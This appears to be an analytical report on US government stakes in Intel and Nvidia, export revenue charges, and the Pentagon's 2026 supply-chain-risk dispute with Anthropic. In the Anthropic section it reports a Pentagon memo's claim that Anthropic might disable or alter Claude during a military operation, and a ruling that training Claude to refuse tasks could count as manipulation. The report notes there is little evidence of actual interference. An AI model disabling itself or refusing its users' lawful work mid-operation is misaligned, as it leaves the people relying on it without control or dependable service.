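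Musk's companies might also need space in Intel's own factories. Tesla and Terafab are considering Intel's foundry for Tesla's custom chips in case Terafab is late, according to a report by The Information cited in DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'ın Terafab projesinden 40 milyar dolarlık ASML siparişi*. They would then compete with Intel's other foundry customers for space while also being Intel's partners in a separate project, which could tempt Intel to put them first.

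Terafab could affect other AI developers even if Intel treated everyone fairly. Terafab has told ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, that it may need up to 100 of them by 2030, at a cost of about $40 billion. ASML is already struggling to deliver orders on time, so foundries that serve the whole market, including Intel's, might have to wait longer for their machines.

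With a 14A licence, Terafab's engineers would also learn a great deal about how well the process works and when it will be ready, probably more than a foundry's early customers usually do, though they wouldn't need to see other customers' designs. Terafab has also hired Gary Jiang, who spent 18 years at Intel running factories in Arizona (Zafar, 2026, *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager*). Jiang presumably knows a lot about running an Intel factory but less about rival developers' plans, since those factories have made mostly Intel's own chips.

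### Customers who prepay or buy shares

In December 2026, Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said some potential foundry customers were interested in paying in advance or buying Intel shares to secure future capacity (Shilov, 2026, *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*). He named no customers, amounts or contracts, according to *Intel-Aktie*, an article on the German investment site aktiencheck.de.

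Intel does not need investment from its foundry customers. It raised $23 billion from its share sale in August and has more than $50 billion in cash, according to MarketBeat's *Intel Sees Data Center Chip Shortage Lasting Into 2027 Despite Capacity Push*. Zinsner said it might still accept an investment from a customer in the right circumstances. Intel wants firm commitments from customers before it pays for new capacity, and a customer that has already invested is less likely to cancel.

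If a customer bought Intel shares instead of prepaying, the effects could last longer. The customer would profit when its rivals bought from Intel, could vote on Intel's directors and might expect favourable treatment in a shortage. Nvidia is already in a similar position, because it owns Intel shares and sells accelerators that compete with the custom chips other companies might ask Intel to make. There is no evidence that Nvidia has received priority or information about rivals as a result.

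A customer that gained a place in Intel's queue by buying shares would have a commercial advantage, just as it would if it had prepaid. The advantage would become political if officials influenced which customers Intel accepted as shareholders, but so far nobody has reported that they have.

### Did the customers come because TSMC was full?

Intel might have won these customers without help from Washington. TSMC's most advanced factories are booked years ahead, and Cook told investors in spring 2026 that supply constraints at Apple's contract manufacturer had held back iPhone sales. In Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*, technology analyst Ben Bajarin says that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are struggling to get enough TSMC capacity for their server processors.

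Intel's manufacturing has also improved. Tan described the 18A yield as "horrible" when he took over in March 2025 and put it at 70% in November 2026. He did not say which measure of yield he meant, but Tom's Hardware considers 70% roughly normal for a new process at this stage (*Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*).

The timing of the Apple talks supports the commercial explanation. If they had lasted more than a year by May 2026, they began before Cook's tariff meetings and before the government owned any Intel shares. Apple was also considering Samsung, so it probably wanted a second supplier, not Intel in particular. The tariff threat may also have weakened by then. Under a trade deal with Taiwan announced in January 2026, companies that invest in the United States can import chips equal to 2.5 times their American capacity without paying future chip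 tariffs. TSMC is building heavily in Arizona, so its customers had less reason to fear tariffs if they stayed with it.

Microsoft does not appear among the companies that officials reportedly pressed. It committed to using 18A in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and has since bought packaging and server processors from Intel. But its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among the executives who vouched for Tan to the White House in August 2025, according to Semafor.

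The commercial explanation is weaker for Nvidia, which invested in Intel within weeks of the government, when Intel's yields were still poor and its foundry had no major customer. The yields mattered less to Nvidia, though, because it was not placing a foundry order. It could have wanted a joint PC processor, a cheap investment or goodwill in Washington, and these motives are hard to separate. Musk had a technical reason for choosing Intel's 14A process, which he expected to be mature by the time Terafab reached full scale.

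The shortage probably explains why companies wanted another foundry, and official pressure may explain why some of them committed to Intel before it had shown that it could deliver. The Journal reported that the government played a major part in getting Apple to negotiate with Intel. An administration official also confirmed the effort, telling reporters that "we have been trying to drum up business for Intel", but it is unclear how much difference it made.

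### The argument over government help

The same official said that the administration was helping Intel because it is a major American chip producer, not because the government owns shares. Trump has similarly argued that the country needs to design and build its chips at home. Intel also could not easily prove its manufacturing process without customers, who would not commit until the process was reliable. The market might not have solved this problem quickly, and officials can help by bringing in the first few orders.

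AI developers could also benefit, even those the government dislikes. A third foundry able to make advanced chips for outside customers would ease the shortage and give a developer refused by one supplier another to try. This benefit depends on Intel being willing to serve companies that are out of favour in Washington.

The claim that the shares are irrelevant is hard to accept in full. When Trump announced the Apple agreement, he also boasted that the government's stake was worth $60 billion (CBS News, *Intel shares leap after Trump says it's working with Apple*). Intel's share price rose about 10% that day, which added roughly $3 billion to $5 billion to the value of the stake, depending on how many of the government's shares had left escrow. Because the government can make money by announcing a customer, it has a financial interest in who Intel's customers are, whatever its original reasons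 for helping.

Scott Lincicome, a trade lawyer at the libertarian Cato Institute, told the Journal that the administration's involvement in Intel's dealings with Apple and Nvidia could set a worrying precedent. He was especially concerned because Intel's foundry, which lost $10.4 billion over four quarters, was not yet fully competitive. He said government support is valuable only while a company keeps improving, and politicians may quickly lose interest if its results worsen.

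His warning matters to AI developers because moving a chip to a new process takes years. If a developer chose Intel partly to please the current administration, official support could disappear before its chips were ready. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is more optimistic about Intel. He sees each new customer and process as a sign of growing trust in its technology, though he also doubts that government backing will give it a lasting advantage.

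### Whether Intel has turned anyone away

No AI developer has publicly said that Intel refused its order or moved it down the queue for political reasons. In every reported case of pressure, officials pushed companies towards Intel.

Some of Intel's customers are waiting, however. Zinsner said that Intel could not meet all the demand for its data-centre processors in 2027 and that he expected the shortage to ease in 2028. Intel intends to honour about ten long-term supply agreements, so buyers without one will probably wait longest. Honouring existing contracts is an ordinary commercial reason for delay. Intel has not disclosed which customers are affected.

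The lack of complaints about the foundry is only weak evidence of equal treatment. Until recently, few AI developers had reason to ask Intel for wafers, and a company that got a poor offer might keep quiet to avoid angering officials or revealing its plans. Intel's choices will be better evidence once 18A-P and 14A are in volume production and Intel has to divide factory capacity between outside customers and its own processors.

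## Nvidia's payments to the US government and the proposal for a stake

The US government owns no shares in Nvidia, but it has had a financial interest in the company's sales since August 2025, when it began claiming part of the revenue from AI accelerators sold to China. It could do this because Nvidia needs an export licence for those sales. In November 2026, US officials helped Jensen Huang get his job back as Nvidia's chief executive. President Trump is now considering a government stake in the company.

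### The 15% charge on H20 sales

The H20 is a less powerful accelerator that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it, which left Nvidia with a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments. Nvidia said in July that the administration had promised to let sales resume, but the licences did not arrive.

Huang then met Trump at the White House on 6 August and agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue, according to Finansavisen's *Nvidia* (2025), a Norwegian summary of American and British reporting. Two days later the Commerce Department began issuing licences. AMD accepted the same rate on its sales to China.

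An Nvidia spokesperson would not discuss the 15% figure but said the company follows "rules the U.S. government sets for our participation in worldwide markets", according to WXXI News' *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025). That describes Nvidia's position fairly, since it could not legally export the chips without a licence. But rules are normally published in advance and apply to everyone in the same situation, whereas this charge came out of a private meeting between the president and Nvidia's chief executive.

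The New York Times expected the government to receive more than $2 billion from the deal, which would have required over $13 billion of sales. Nvidia earned about $60 million from the H20 under the August licences, according to the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report. The government's 15% would have been about $9 million, and it is unclear whether the government collected it.

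### The 25% tariff on H200 sales

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. This time the administration gave the charge a legal form. Jacobs's *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips* describes it as a tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. The tariff applies when a company imports the chips into the United States and then sells them abroad. Chips for American data centres are exempt.

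TSMC makes the H200, so without the new rules Nvidia would have had little reason to send the chips to China through the United States. The export licence requires a laboratory in the United States to test every shipment, so the chips become imports and are subject to the tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains the detour.

| | 15% charge | 25% charge |
|---|---|---|
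| Nvidia's chip | H20 | H200 |
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Legal form | Negotiated alongside export licences | Tariff on chips that pass through the United States |
| Nvidia's reported sales | About $60 million | $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, and under $0.9 billion in the quarter before |
| Charge on those sales | About $9 million | Up to about $0.8 billion |

The last figure is only an estimate. Nvidia's sales figures cover all licensed Hopper data-centre chips, not just the H200, and a tariff depends on an import's declared value, which may differ from the final price. Importers normally pay tariffs when goods enter the country, so the government has probably received some money, but Nvidia has not disclosed how much.

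Nvidia (2026) said in its report for the quarter ending in July that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers and did not expect to. But in public it said the new framework "strikes a thoughtful balance that is great for America".

Sales were slow to start because China also restricted imports of the H200 to encourage the use of domestic chips. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Even the $2.4 billion in quarterly sales was only about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion. The government's claim on Nvidia's sales is therefore small so far, and it will bring in little more unless shipments resume.

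### How a revenue share changes the government's incentives

Early demand for the H200 gives an idea of what could happen in a shortage. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of the chips at around $27,000 each, according to a Reuters report cited by Lilly in *NVIDIA Reportedly Wants China To Pay 100% Upfront*. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to Liberal.gr, a Greek news site that also drew on Reuters.

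Suppose those 700,000 chips are the entire supply, and American AI developers would buy all of them at the same price. The government receives no tariff on a chip Nvidia sells to an American developer, but it receives 25% of $27,000, or $6,750, on a chip sold to a Chinese company. Selling all of them to China would bring the government about $4.7 billion. Leaving aside the income tax Nvidia pays on either sale, the government makes more money when American developers get fewer chips.

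Nvidia, by contrast, has an immediate incentive to favor American buyers, because it keeps the full $27,000 from an American sale but only $20,250 from a Chinese one. It may still want to sell to China, because Huang has long argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors.

The licence rules limit the conflict. Nvidia may ship no more than half as many of these chips to China as it ships to customers in the United States, so at most about 233,000 of the 700,000 could go to China. At that limit, the government would collect about $1.6 billion. Exports also must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and Congress has considered proposals to give those customers priority by law. But the Commerce Department decides whether Nvidia has met the conditions, so the government judges whether the American market has enough chips while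 earning money only if some are exported.

A few billion dollars is a small sum for the US government, and security officials have strong reasons to resist extra sales to China. The tariff also gives the government no reason to prefer one American AI developer to another. It matters mainly as a precedent, because a charge on only some sales gives the government an interest in who the customer is. If the government instead took an equal share of all Nvidia's sales, it would gain from high prices but not from favouring any type of customer.

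### Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and director on 12 November 2026 after acknowledging a relationship with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, and lawmakers are examining whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia's chips to China. According to the Hindustan Times, Jensen Huang has said he does not believe she was an intelligence asset, that he gave her no confidential information and that, to his knowledge, Megaspeed diverted no chips.

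Nvidia's board at first treated Huang's departure as final. On 17 November its chairman, Harvey Jones, said the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", and the company was already working with a recruitment firm, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). Six days later the board unanimously reinstated him. *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says* (Yeni Şafak) reports that Trump had contacted the company personally and that senior officials had assured the board that Huang's return posed no risk to national security.

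The board may also have had commercial reasons to change its mind. Nvidia lost market value while Huang was away and has since recovered some of it. If the security concern was the main obstacle to his return, the officials' assurances removed it, and a board could reasonably rely on them. Still, the government, which owned no shares, had more influence over who runs Nvidia than most shareholders ever have.

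The worry for AI developers is that Huang now owes his position partly to the president. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, describes this as a new form of leverage over Huang and argues that Trump has already shown he can bully the board. No reporting so far suggests that anyone in the administration has asked Huang to favour or refuse a particular customer, but he would find such a request harder to turn down than a month earlier.

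### The proposed stake in Nvidia

Days after the Intel deal in August 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea of a similar stake in Nvidia. He said he didn't think the company needed financial support, according to Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*.

Trump revived the idea on the day Huang returned. He told CNBC that he would have "loved" to take a stake but was worried about legal problems, such as accusations of insider trading. The next day he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late". On 1 December Semafor reported that senior White House officials thought his remarks should be taken seriously. He had not yet raised the proposal with Nvidia, and no details had emerged about the size, structure or timing of a stake.

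The government could not convert grants into shares as it did with Intel, because it has given Nvidia no comparable grants, as The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* points out. It would have to buy the shares. Nvidia paid an average of about $210 for its own shares in the quarter to July 2026, and at that price a tenth of the company would cost roughly $500 billion. The administration could hardly spend that much without the approval of Congress, which the Democrats will control from January.

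Nvidia could instead give the government new shares in return for concessions such as lower tariffs or permission to export better chips. This is plausible because the government has already traded export licences for a share of revenue. It would also be more worrying for Nvidia's customers, because the company would have given up part of its ownership to keep officials satisfied.

### Why a stake in Nvidia would affect more developers

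A developer that distrusts Intel's foundry can avoid it, but Nvidia supplies nearly every AI developer, directly or indirectly. Nvidia reported supply constraints in the summer of 2026 as it began shipping Rubin, its newest generation, so its decisions about who gets chips first affect most of the industry.

Nvidia also finances some of its customers. It put $18.6 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in the quarter to April, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Some of the money went to AI developers that may use Nvidia's products through the cloud. By July Nvidia held equity investments worth $99 billion, not all of them in AI developers, and had committed another $25 billion.

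Nvidia's largest known commitment to a single developer is its August 2026 agreement to guarantee part of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a planned data-centre campus in Ohio, up to $105 billion. OpenAI will lease the campus for 20 years, and with few exceptions it will contain only Nvidia's computing equipment. The guarantees take effect as the data centres open, starting in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, and end if OpenAI obtains a good enough credit rating.

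Nvidia argues that AI developers and smaller cloud companies have plenty of demand but cannot borrow cheaply enough to build what they need. Its guarantees help them borrow more cheaply and may well make more computing power available overall. The guarantees also give Nvidia a strong reason to keep OpenAI in business. If chips were scarce and OpenAI needed them to earn its rent, Nvidia could lose billions by serving a rival first.

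That would be a commercial reason for unequal treatment, but if the government owned part of Nvidia, outsiders would find it much harder to tell commercial reasons from political ones. The government would also share in the gains and losses on Nvidia's investments. With a 10% stake, its indirect share of Nvidia's portfolio would be worth about $10 billion, more than it paid for its shares in Intel. An official who wanted to help or hurt a developer could press Nvidia about investments and guarantees as well as chips, and a developer might never learn why Nvidia had declined to back its data centre.

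### Proposed stakes in AI developers

The administration has also discussed owning part of the AI developers. Trump confirmed in June 2026 that officials were considering a plan under which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that could pay dividends to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trump said that their views on the economics "aren't that far apart".

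The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, partly to ease political pressure over the risks of its models (Wang, 2026, *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*). A company that offers shares to improve its relations with the government presumably expects better treatment than it would otherwise get.

Owning part of both a supplier and one of its customers would give the government a financial reason to favor that customer over its rivals. Suppose the government held 10% of Nvidia, 5% of OpenAI and none of a rival developer, and that either developer could earn a $10,000 profit from an accelerator. If both paid the same price, Nvidia would make the same profit from either sale, but the government's stake in OpenAI would earn $500 only if OpenAI got the chip. If the rival offered Nvidia more, the government would receive only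 a tenth of the extra money, so the rival would have to pay over $5,000 more than OpenAI before the government did better from selling to it.

Nvidia's managers would not have to act on this. Their duty is to the company and all its shareholders, most of whom would prefer the higher price. The risk arises because the government, as a shareholder, would also control Nvidia's export licences and could make its wishes known informally.

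If the government held equal stakes in every developer, it would lose its reason to favour OpenAI over the others. But it would be unlikely to hold shares in new companies, foreign ones or any that refused to give them up, and these would be the only developers whose success earned it nothing. Developers might feel they had to offer shares to be treated like their competitors.

### The argument about referees

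Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, objects to government stakes in general. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, he says the government should be a neutral referee when it regulates companies or buys from them. He argues that "the referee now has a personal stake in the teams", so the government may help the companies it partly owns and disadvantage their competitors. He also criticises the administration for building its portfolio without legislation. When the government took stakes in banks during the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had approved the programme.

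The administration mainly argues that taxpayers should get something back when they support a company. Officials say Trump regularly seeks such returns from firms that ask for federal help. By April 2026 the government's Intel shares were worth $36 billion, a paper gain of $27 billion. The administration also cites security, and Bessent has said that the United States must be self-sufficient in critical industries after neglecting them for decades. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research group, agrees that the investments could help secure supply chains, but warns that they could underperform and look like cronyism.

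These arguments are reasonable for Intel, which needed money and runs factories that the government wants to keep in the country. They are much weaker for Nvidia, which made a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 2026 without a government grant. Taxpayers already share in Nvidia's success through its income tax, which was $23.4 billion for the first half of the financial year, and the government can restrict its exports without owning any of it. The returns argument doesn't really address DeHaven's objection either, because he objects to the government profiting when its own companies do well.

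Officials' private interests further complicate the government's role as referee. Trump personally owns Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars. The White House says that outside financial institutions manage his investments independently, and denies that its efforts to reinstate Huang were a conflict of interest.

In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was drafting rules on sales of Nvidia's chips to data centres in Southeast Asia, and favoured a less strict version. Swanson, Krolik and Mozur found in *Nvidia row* that Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he once led and his sons now run, has done business with several data-centre companies that the rules could affect. They found no evidence that this influenced him, and his department says he has complied with all his ethics agreements.

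### Why counts of government stakes differ

The government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute analysis. CSIS said in February 2026 that the government had committed about $10 billion for stakes in dozens of businesses, most of it for Intel.

The total depends partly on what is included. Cato counts US Steel, where the government has a golden share, and Lithium Americas, where it received warrants for 5% of the company, but a list of ordinary shareholdings would leave out both. The total also depends on the date. In May 2026, after the CSIS report, the Commerce Department agreed to take shares in nine companies working on quantum computing, including the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. Reports can also differ on the size of a single stake. Deutscher puts the GlobalFoundries stake at 1%, while CBS News puts it at roughly 2%.

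Dollar totals differ even more, depending on whether they are based on what the government paid or what the shares are now worth. By April, the government's Intel shares were worth four times what it had paid for them.

Nvidia would not appear in a list of government shareholdings, so an AI developer that used such a list to judge which suppliers depend on Washington would miss the company that sells it most of its chips.

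## Anthropic's dispute with the US government and its chip suppliers

No US official is known to have asked Intel or Nvidia to turn away an AI developer. But in February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told every company that does business with the US military to stop dealing with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Taken literally, the order covered many of the companies Anthropic depends on for chips and computing power. The courts have since blocked it, but a narrower measure against Anthropic remains in force.

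### The contract dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

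That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Neither side disputes this history, which comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

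On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon's partners from working with it. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to fill its orders. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

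### The ban on "any commercial activity"

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

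A cloud company that rents servers to Anthropic and also runs computer systems for the Pentagon would have had to give up one of them as a customer, because renting out servers is commercial activity. Hegseth made no exception for existing contracts, and the six months he allowed the Pentagon did not apply to its contractors. The order was also close to unworkable because Anthropic had to keep serving the Pentagon during those six months, but the Pentagon got Claude through other companies' platforms, and those companies would have broken the ban by providing it.

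The effect on a chipmaker would have depended on its place in the supply chain. Intel makes defence chips under the Secure Enclave programme, so it could not have sold processors to Anthropic or manufactured a chip for it. An accelerator designer with military contracts could not have sold to Anthropic directly, but could perhaps have sold to a cloud company that had no such contracts and was free to rent the chips to Anthropic. The effect on TSMC is less clear because its chips mostly reach the military inside other companies' products, and Hegseth did not say whether "supplier" included indirect suppliers.

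The government later conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to issue this ban. He could still have enforced it, because the Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its contractors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the Pentagon could quietly decline to give new contracts to companies that kept dealing with Anthropic. A company denied a contract this way would have had trouble proving why.

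### The two designations in March

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. No American company had received such a designation before, according to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Mayer Brown. Both designations were much narrower than his post. They restrict the use of Anthropic's products in work for the Pentagon, but not what the Pentagon's contractors sell to Anthropic.

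One designation used Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which concerns national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons. The designation barred Anthropic from supplying these systems, directly or as a subcontractor. At a court hearing in March, the government agreed that a contractor with a general licence could still use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for such a system. It also confirmed that contractors would not lose their Pentagon work for using Anthropic's products elsewhere, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*.

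The other designation was made under Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It is broader and covers Pentagon purchases of information technology in general. A standard contract clause forbids contractors from supplying or using Anthropic's products "as part of the performance" of the contract, even if nothing made by Anthropic reaches the government. A contractor that discovers such use has three business days to report it and ten to submit a plan to address it. The contractor can also request a waiver.

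Suppose Intel's engineers used Claude Code to write software for making a Secure Enclave chip. Section 3252 would probably allow this, given what the government said in court. Section 4713 would require Intel to report the use and then stop it or get a waiver, if Intel's contract contained the clause. Neither designation would apply if the engineers used it on an ordinary laptop processor, and neither would stop Intel from making an AI accelerator for Anthropic.

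A cloud company could likewise rent servers to Anthropic and offer Claude to its commercial customers, as long as it kept Claude out of its work for the Pentagon.

| Measure | May a military contractor sell chips or computing power to Anthropic? | May it use Claude? | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's ban of 27 February | No | No | Annulled, with a permanent injunction |
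| Section 3252 designation | Yes | Yes, except as a product supplied for national security systems | Annulled, with a permanent injunction |
| Section 4713 designation | Yes | Yes, except in work for the Pentagon | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Contractors may find it hard to separate their Pentagon work from their other work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* raises the question of whether the clause covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a Pentagon contract. It predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the problem. A chipmaker that did so could still supply chips to Anthropic.

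### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a Section 4713 designation. It challenged the other measures in a federal district court in California. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of that court issued a preliminary injunction blocking Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation, which took effect a week later. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers.

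The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The government argued that Hegseth could not have meant his ban literally, since he lacked the power to impose it. Lin rejected this argument because his words were unqualified, he had never withdrawn them, and several law firms had warned clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. She ruled the ban unlawful and called it a "secondary boycott", an attempt to hurt a company by stopping others from dealing with it.

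She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. In her view, the law was aimed at hidden attacks, and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin said that risk applied to many software suppliers.

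Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. An email from Michael supports her doubts about the security rationale. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he wrote to Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

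Lin found that the Commerce Department was among the agencies that had violated Anthropic's rights and taken part in unlawful retaliation against the company. Commerce holds the government's Intel shares, the largest known government stake in a US chipmaker. Several of its offices had removed Anthropic's products from their systems in early March. Lin rejected a separate claim against Commerce because the evidence did not show that the department had made a final decision. Her ruling describes no contact between Commerce and Intel about Anthropic.

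Lin annulled Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation, made the injunction permanent, and refused the government's request for a seven-day delay. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) calls the decision the clearest limit so far on reprisals against technology suppliers that speak out about how their products should be used. Agencies may still end their contracts with Anthropic if they do so lawfully.

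### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic has so far lost in the D.C. Circuit, where three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the Section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The harm was limited partly because contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to the order, which is reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

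In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the same D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the ruling as saying that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

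The two rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean, since the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law, but they are much harder to reconcile on free speech. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term. It noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy from the company and kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. Lin thought the negotiations and the public punishment had proceeded separately. Michael's memo supports her reading, because it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen.

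The courts also gave different weight to Claude's record in government. The D.C. Circuit said that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. Lin described one such incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Both courts discussed a disagreement over Claude's use in an overseas operation. Lin wrote that an Anthropic executive had raised a question with a software vendor, and that Amodei then assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. There is therefore little evidence of actual interference, but Section 4713 requires only a risk of it, and judges usually defer to the Pentagon's predictions about such risks.

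Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, like the sabotage listed beside it. Otherwise, she wrote, a contractor with lawful conditions on its products must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

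Her concern also applies to Anthropic's suppliers. The National Law Review suggests that the Pentagon could now designate an online software company because it can cut off customers who don't pay, or a developer because it can send out updates. Cloud companies can also cut off customers, and many chips run software that their makers update. A supplier with large military contracts therefore has a new reason to avoid angering the Pentagon, and might keep its distance from a customer the Pentagon dislikes. The Pentagon would still have to show that the supplier itself posed a risk, and selling chips to Anthropic would not be enough.

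On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

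National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in the California case since the permanent injunction. The government could try to revive its paused appeal there now that the D.C. Circuit has ruled. Even if it succeeded, it would struggle to restore the ban on commercial activity, because it has conceded that no statute supports the ban.

### What Anthropic's suppliers did

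No chip or cloud supplier is known to have stopped or delayed sales to Anthropic because of the dispute. Anthropic had to show in court that the government's actions had harmed it, and the loss of a major supplier would have been strong evidence of that harm. Lin's account of the harm covers customers, business partners and investors but mentions no supplier that refused to serve the company.

Defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. Some companies were evidently more cautious than Hegseth's post required. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency that Hegseth has no authority over.

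Suppliers had less reason than contractors to drop Anthropic. A contractor can replace Claude with another model fairly quickly, but a cloud company that dropped Anthropic would lose a very large customer. The formal letters that followed Hegseth's post also did not cover commercial contracts, as Mayer Brown told clients on 10 March. Parts of the government were soon working with Anthropic again. In April Amodei had constructive talks at the White House about Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

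SpaceX, a major military contractor, leases computing power to Anthropic. Hegseth's ban would have forbidden this arrangement, but the Section 4713 designation does not.

However, the episode was a limited test of how suppliers behave under pressure. Only about five weeks passed between Hegseth's post and the date the injunction took effect, while customers reserve advanced chips years ahead. A supplier could have waited for the court to rule without changing any deliveries. It could also have offered Anthropic less capacity for 2028, and Anthropic might have kept quiet about this to avoid worrying its investors and other suppliers.

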